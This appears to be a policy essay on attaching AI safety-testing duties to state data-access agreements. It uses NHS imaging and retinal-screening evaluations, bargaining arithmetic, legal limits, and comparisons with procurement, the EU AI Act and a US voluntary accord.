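NHS England's contracts and the EU's permits mainly protect the people whose records are in the data. A trained model can also harm people whose records it never used, for example by missing tumours in scans from an unfamiliar type of scanner. A state could use access to reduce that risk by making the developer test the model. The possible duties range from narrow to very broad:

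1. Testing the model on public data that the state has held back from training.
2. Reporting the model's errors separately for different groups of patients, such as by age or ethnicity.
3. Reporting incidents in which the released model may have harmed someone.
4. Having outside experts evaluate the model before release, which means testing what it can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause.
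5. Accepting safety duties that cover all the developer's models, including those that never used the data.

### Public support with conditions attached

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *Rethinking the social contract between the state and business* that governments should make public funding conditional on firms meeting requirements that serve the government's goals. Tennison extends this argument to data, reasoning that giving a company access to public data can be seen as an investment in the company.

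Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, define a condition as a change in behaviour that a firm accepts in return for a public benefit, and that the benefit would not have produced by itself. For example, a requirement that a subsidised exporter train its workers is a condition, but the increase in exports that the subsidy itself causes is not. By this definition, a clause requiring tests that a developer already runs is not a condition, because it does not change the developer's behaviour.

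They sort conditions by the behaviour a government wants: affordable access to the product, work towards a social goal, profit-sharing, or reinvestment. Safety testing fits best under social goals. They warn that a "shopping list" of detailed conditions can stifle innovation, and advise governments to set a clear goal and leave the method open. For a model that reads scans, a government might cap the share of cancers the model can miss in each large age group, without setting rules on how the developer builds it.

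The evidence on whether conditions work is mixed. Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard, reviews Mazzucato and Rodrik's cases and concludes that conditions succeed when they are clear and the government can monitor and enforce them. German loans for energy-efficient buildings returned about four euros to the state for each euro invested, while clientelism and sometimes organised crime undermined Italy's regional subsidies. None of the cases involves data, and Mazzucato and Rodrik set out to describe conditions, not to measure their effects.

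Their argument also assumes that the state is giving the developer public support. A developer that pays the full value of access receives none, so it has no reason to accept further duties.

### What a developer will accept

Let F be the fee and D the cost of the duties. With access, the developer makes V − F − D. With its next best source it makes b. It will therefore accept only if

F + D ≤ V − b

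The right-hand side is the developer's reservation price.

If access is worth £20 million to a developer and the next best source is worth £12 million, the developer can spend up to £8 million on the fee and duties together. A £3 million fee leaves £5 million for duties, so the developer will turn down access that requires a £6 million evaluation, and the state will get neither the fee nor the test. If the state cuts the fee to £2 million, the total falls to £8 million, which is just acceptable to the developer.

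A duty therefore costs the state money even when the developer pays for the work. If the two sides split the gain from a deal evenly, each extra £1 the developer must spend on duties lowers the fee by 50p, so the £6 million evaluation costs the state £3 million in lost fees. If a public laboratory could do the same evaluation for £1 million, the state should run it there and charge the higher fee.

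D includes the tester's fee, any cost of delay and, for a developer that suspects its model is weak, the sales it expects to lose when the results come out. A testing duty may therefore drive away the developers of the worst models, who can still train on other data and sell to the same hospitals. For a developer with a good model, D could even be negative, because independent results help to sell the model.

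### A start-up, a drug company and a frontier developer

A start-up that would pay up to £2 million for NHS scans can afford to have its model tested on scans held back from training. At Barts Health's prices, ten days of staff time and a month on an H100 machine cost about £10,000. Labelling 5,000 test scans adds about £42,000 if a radiologist on £100 an hour takes five minutes per scan, and the hospital can reuse the labels for the next developer.

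Waiting for the results may cost a developer more than the test itself. In 2021 NHSX, then the NHS's technology unit, invited developers to have their Covid chest-scan models tested on unseen images. NHSX's *Performance Assessment Call* estimated that this would take 12 to 16 weeks. A start-up with five staff on £60,000 each spends about £92,000 on salaries in 16 weeks, so it needs to be able to do other work while it waits. NHSX paid for the tests, and developers could use the report as evidence when they applied for regulatory approval. Many start-ups would want a test on those terms. But a £500,000 outside evaluation could bankrupt a company with £300,000 in the bank, even if the data were worth far more to it in the long run.

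A drug company has the money but may be more sensitive to delay. Suppose it wants to train a model that finds suitable patients for a trial, and access to the public data is worth £5 million more to it than its next best source. It would willingly pay a £330,000 fee and £200,000 for a test. But if the test delays the trial by three months and the drug would earn £100 million a year, the company loses about £25 million of sales, because the patent still expires on the same date. If the drug has a one-in-four chance of reaching the market, the expected loss is about £6 million, which is more than the company gains from access, so it will refuse the terms.

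The duty should also fit what the company makes. A model that selects trial patients could wrongly exclude older people or ethnic minorities, so it makes sense to require the company to report errors by group. A company that only counts side effects in the records has no model to test.

Frontier developers build the most capable general models. One of them, Anthropic, had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, or about $185 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A licence priced at $73 million a year, the higher estimate for Tempus's clinical records, equals less than ten hours' revenue. The data may be worth more to a buyer than their price, but even ten times that price would equal only about four days' revenue.

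A $5 million evaluation of one model trained on the data would cost Anthropic less than the $73 million the data are worth to it. A duty that held back all its new models for a week would probably cost more than that, since Anthropic earns about $1.3 billion a week and losing even a tenth of that would exceed the data's value. Although Anthropic could afford the testing, with operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter, it would weigh the cost of the duty against the value of this one dataset, and could do without it. It can also take published government data under an open licence, which imposes no such duties.

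Governments can impose company-wide conditions when they offer enough in return. The US CHIPS Act subsidises semiconductor factories, and Pamilih notes that it limits recipients' expansion of chip manufacturing in "countries of concern". This condition applies well beyond the subsidised factory, but some of the grants were worth billions of dollars to a single company. For data worth $73 million, a state could more realistically ask a frontier developer to share the results of safety tests it already runs. Sharing them would cost the company little, and the state might still learn something new.

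### Scarce records and joint action

A state has more leverage when its records are hard to replace. In the £20 million example, if the next best source were worth only £5 million, the developer could spend up to £15 million on fees and duties, enough to cover the £6 million evaluation. Ivarsson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Britain's health data are "unique in the world". Decades of linked records for a whole population are rare, but a developer may need only a few million good scans, which other countries can supply.

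States can also increase their leverage by acting together. Suppose the developer's next best source is Danish and Denmark requires the same £6 million evaluation. This cuts the Danish option's value to the developer from £12 million to £6 million. British access is still worth £11 million after the £3 million fee and the evaluation, so the developer now accepts the terms it refused before. If it uses both countries' records, mutual recognition of evaluations would spare it a second one.

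A developer could still avoid a testing duty if a third source of records didn't impose one. If American records were worth £11.5 million to the developer, it would use those instead. Each government would also be tempted to drop the duty to attract developers that other governments had put off. A shared law removes that temptation among the countries it binds. The European Health Data Space will give every EU member state the same basic permit rules, so a testing duty in those rules would be harder to avoid than one in a single country's contracts.

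Joint action would influence frontier developers less. If thirty countries each had data worth $73 million a year to Anthropic, the total would be about $2.2 billion, or 12 days of its revenue. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores diminishing returns. Access worth that much might be enough to secure thorough evaluations of models trained on the data, but not control over how the company releases its other models.

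### What the law allows

HDRS cannot freely lower its fees in exchange for more testing, because it has to recover its full costs. If serving the developer in the example costs £2.5 million and the fee is £2 million, ministers would have to cover the other £500,000. The health department could instead contribute £500,000 to the evaluation, though that might count as a subsidy to the developer.

A public body must also use its powers for the purposes Parliament gave them. Making a company test a scan reader trained on NHS scans clearly serves a health purpose, but making it test an unrelated coding assistant does not. English planning law limits a similar kind of bargain. When a council grants planning permission in return for a housebuilder paying for something, such as a new road junction, the payment must be necessary, directly related to the development, and reasonable in scale. No such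 rule governs data agreements, but a judge reviewing one might well ask the same questions.

Proportionality means matching the testing to the possible harm. A model that predicts missed appointments needs much less testing than one that doctors use to rule out cancer.

Equal treatment means that developers with similar projects should face similar safety duties. The safest approach is to base these duties on what the model will do. Duties or discounts based on nationality could breach trade agreements, and a clause that applied only to large companies would exempt a start-up whose product carried the same risk.

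A company could agree in 2027 to test a model it released in 2024, but that duty would be hard to justify as relevant because the public data played no part in the model. More often, a start-up will fine-tune an older general model made by another company, and it cannot promise anything about how that company trained or tested the original. The duty should therefore cover the start-up's finished product, including any faults inherited from the original model.

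### Why developers' own reports are not enough

The easiest way to check a model is to ask the developer how well it works. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what happens when American local governments do this. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, asks companies selling AI to governments to fill in a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions. The researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

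Companies described the intended use of their products fairly well, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. But 22 got the lowest score for training data, which meant they gave little or no relevant information. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave figures that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No company reported a result on a publicly available dataset.

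The interviews help to explain why. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. Vendors also worried about legal risk and about helping competitors. Some officials lacked the expertise to judge technical answers, and the coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete.

These forms were voluntary, whereas a data agreement could require specific figures and keep trade secrets confidential. Self-reporting may therefore work better under a contract than it did in the study. But a company would still choose its own test cases and could leave out bad results. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using such forms as a starting point, followed by outside testing.

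### Testing on held-back public data

Public bodies are well placed to provide that outside testing because they can hold back data that no developer has seen. During the pandemic, hospitals contributed images to the NHS's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, and the NHS held back about half of them for testing, according to Digital Health (2021).

Under NHSX's procedure, independent assessors chose the performance measures before the test began. The developer stated what the model was for and installed it on a cloud system that NHSX controlled. NHSX could then lock the developer out while the assessors ran the model. The developer never saw the test images, and the assessors were bound to keep its software confidential.

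NHS England's *NCCID case study setting standards for testing artificial intelligence* describes a trial of this approach on five models, from a research team, a global company and three start-ups. The assessors checked accuracy by age, ethnicity and sex, tested how each model performed with different scanners and with patients who had other illnesses, and reported the results to the developers. The case study gives no accuracy figures, so it shows that such testing is feasible but not whether the models worked well.

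*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a larger test, which compared commercial systems that look for diabetic eye disease. The test used 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. None of the images had been used to train the systems. The researchers ran the systems in a secure environment and did not give the vendors the human graders' answers. All the systems had European approval as medical devices or were seeking it.

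The systems caught between 83.7% and 98.7% of cases that needed a referral. The screening programme expects human graders to catch more than 85%, so at least one system fell short. For the most serious disease, every system caught more than 95%, with little difference between groups of patients.

False alarms varied much more. Among patients with no visible disease, the best system flagged 4.3% and the worst 61.4%. In a screening programme, human graders would have to review everyone flagged. The gap in false-alarm rates between groups also varied, from 0.5 percentage points in the most consistent system to 44 in the least. A hospital could not have learned about these differences from a single overall accuracy figure.

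Reporting errors by group takes a lot of data. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they needed about 200,000 visits to compare detection of the rarest serious disease across three ethnic groups. Few start-ups could collect that many, so the duty is practical only if the state supplies the test set. The report should also include human staff's errors by group. Graders caught 99.4% of active cases of the most serious disease in people under 30 but only 91.7% in people aged 75 and over, so a model with a similar gap might be no worse than current practice.

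Only eight of the 25 invited companies took part. It isn't clear why the rest declined, but some may have feared publicity, since the study names each system. A data agreement could require such tests, but only from companies that need the data. Such a requirement would not have affected a company that trained its eye-screening system abroad.

The state should also limit the number of attempts at the test and hold back some cases for a final test, because a developer can raise its score by trying repeatedly. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 1,000 cases will vary by about one percentage point through luck. A developer that submitted 20 equally good versions with unrelated errors could raise its best score by nearly two points without improving the model.

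The body that profits from a model should not test it. A hospital with a 4% royalty on a scan reader gains if the test goes well, and an assessor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. NHSX avoided the second problem by commissioning and paying the assessors itself. Blackwood told the Lords that HDRS would support the "development and validation of AI". If HDRS also depends on developers' fees, it should leave the assessment to another body.

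### Other ways to impose the same duties

Medical device law already requires much of what a state might want from software that reads scans. In Britain and the EU, manufacturers have to show that a device is safe and performs as intended before they sell it, and report serious incidents afterwards. These duties apply wherever the training data came from. They do not normally apply to a general chatbot whose maker does not market it for medical use, even if patients ask it about their symptoms. The eye-screening study suggests that hospitals can learn little from approval alone about which product to choose. Tests on public data can provide that information, but NHSX was clear that its test did not replace regulatory approval.

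Procurement gives a state more leverage over the products it buys than data access does. If a company could earn £10 million by selling a scan reader to the NHS, a rule that the NHS will buy only tested products would put all of that revenue at risk, whichever country's scans the company used for training. The IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024) puts public procurement worldwide at about $13 trillion a year. Procurement gives no leverage over products that governments do not buy, and a frontier developer with mostly private customers could decline a public contract as easily as a dataset.

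The EU's AI Act applies directly to those developers. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, a date that was not postponed, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions. In July the EU postponed other parts of the Act through an amending law, which is separate from its proposals on public data. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment now apply from December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in medical devices apply from August 2028 (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*). A testing clause in a health data agreement could require some of the same work before then.

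The United States has taken a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and the companies choose them. Even so, the accord covers more of these companies' work than any data agreement is likely to, and the government secured it without offering them a dataset.

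### Which duties belong in a data agreement

| Duty | Suitable for a data agreement? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-back data | Yes | Procurement |
| Errors by patient group | Yes, if the state has a large enough test set | Procurement, device law |
| Incident reports | Partly | Device law, AI law |
| Outside evaluation before release | Only for high-risk models that depend on scarce data | AI law |
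| Duties covering all models | No | AI law |

The first two duties are relevant to the data, fairly cheap, and easy to enforce if the test takes place before the weights leave the secure environment. The agreement should require the developer to publish the results, but it should usually let the regulator or the hospitals that buy the product set the pass marks, because they can judge what accuracy a particular use needs.

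Incident reporting is harder to enforce because it starts after the developer has the model. The contract should at least require the developer to tell the data controller if the model leaks patients' details, since other safety laws may not treat a leak as an incident. The state can do some of the checking for missed diagnoses itself. Ivarsson wants HDRS to help monitor drugs and devices after they go on sale. If hospitals recorded which model had read each scan, researchers could look for patients the model had cleared who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. This check would not depend on the company's honesty, though some of those cancers would have been invisible on the original scan.

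An outside evaluation makes sense for a model such as a large generative one trained on a whole population's medical histories, where few other countries could supply the data and a failure could affect many patients. For most other models, it would use money that could pay for data cleaning or a better test set.

A state needs a general law to impose duties that cover all of a developer's models, even if its data is valuable enough to bargain for them. If the duties were only a condition of access, a company that accepted them would bear costs that its competitors avoided by never asking for the data, and the most careless developer could be among those competitors.
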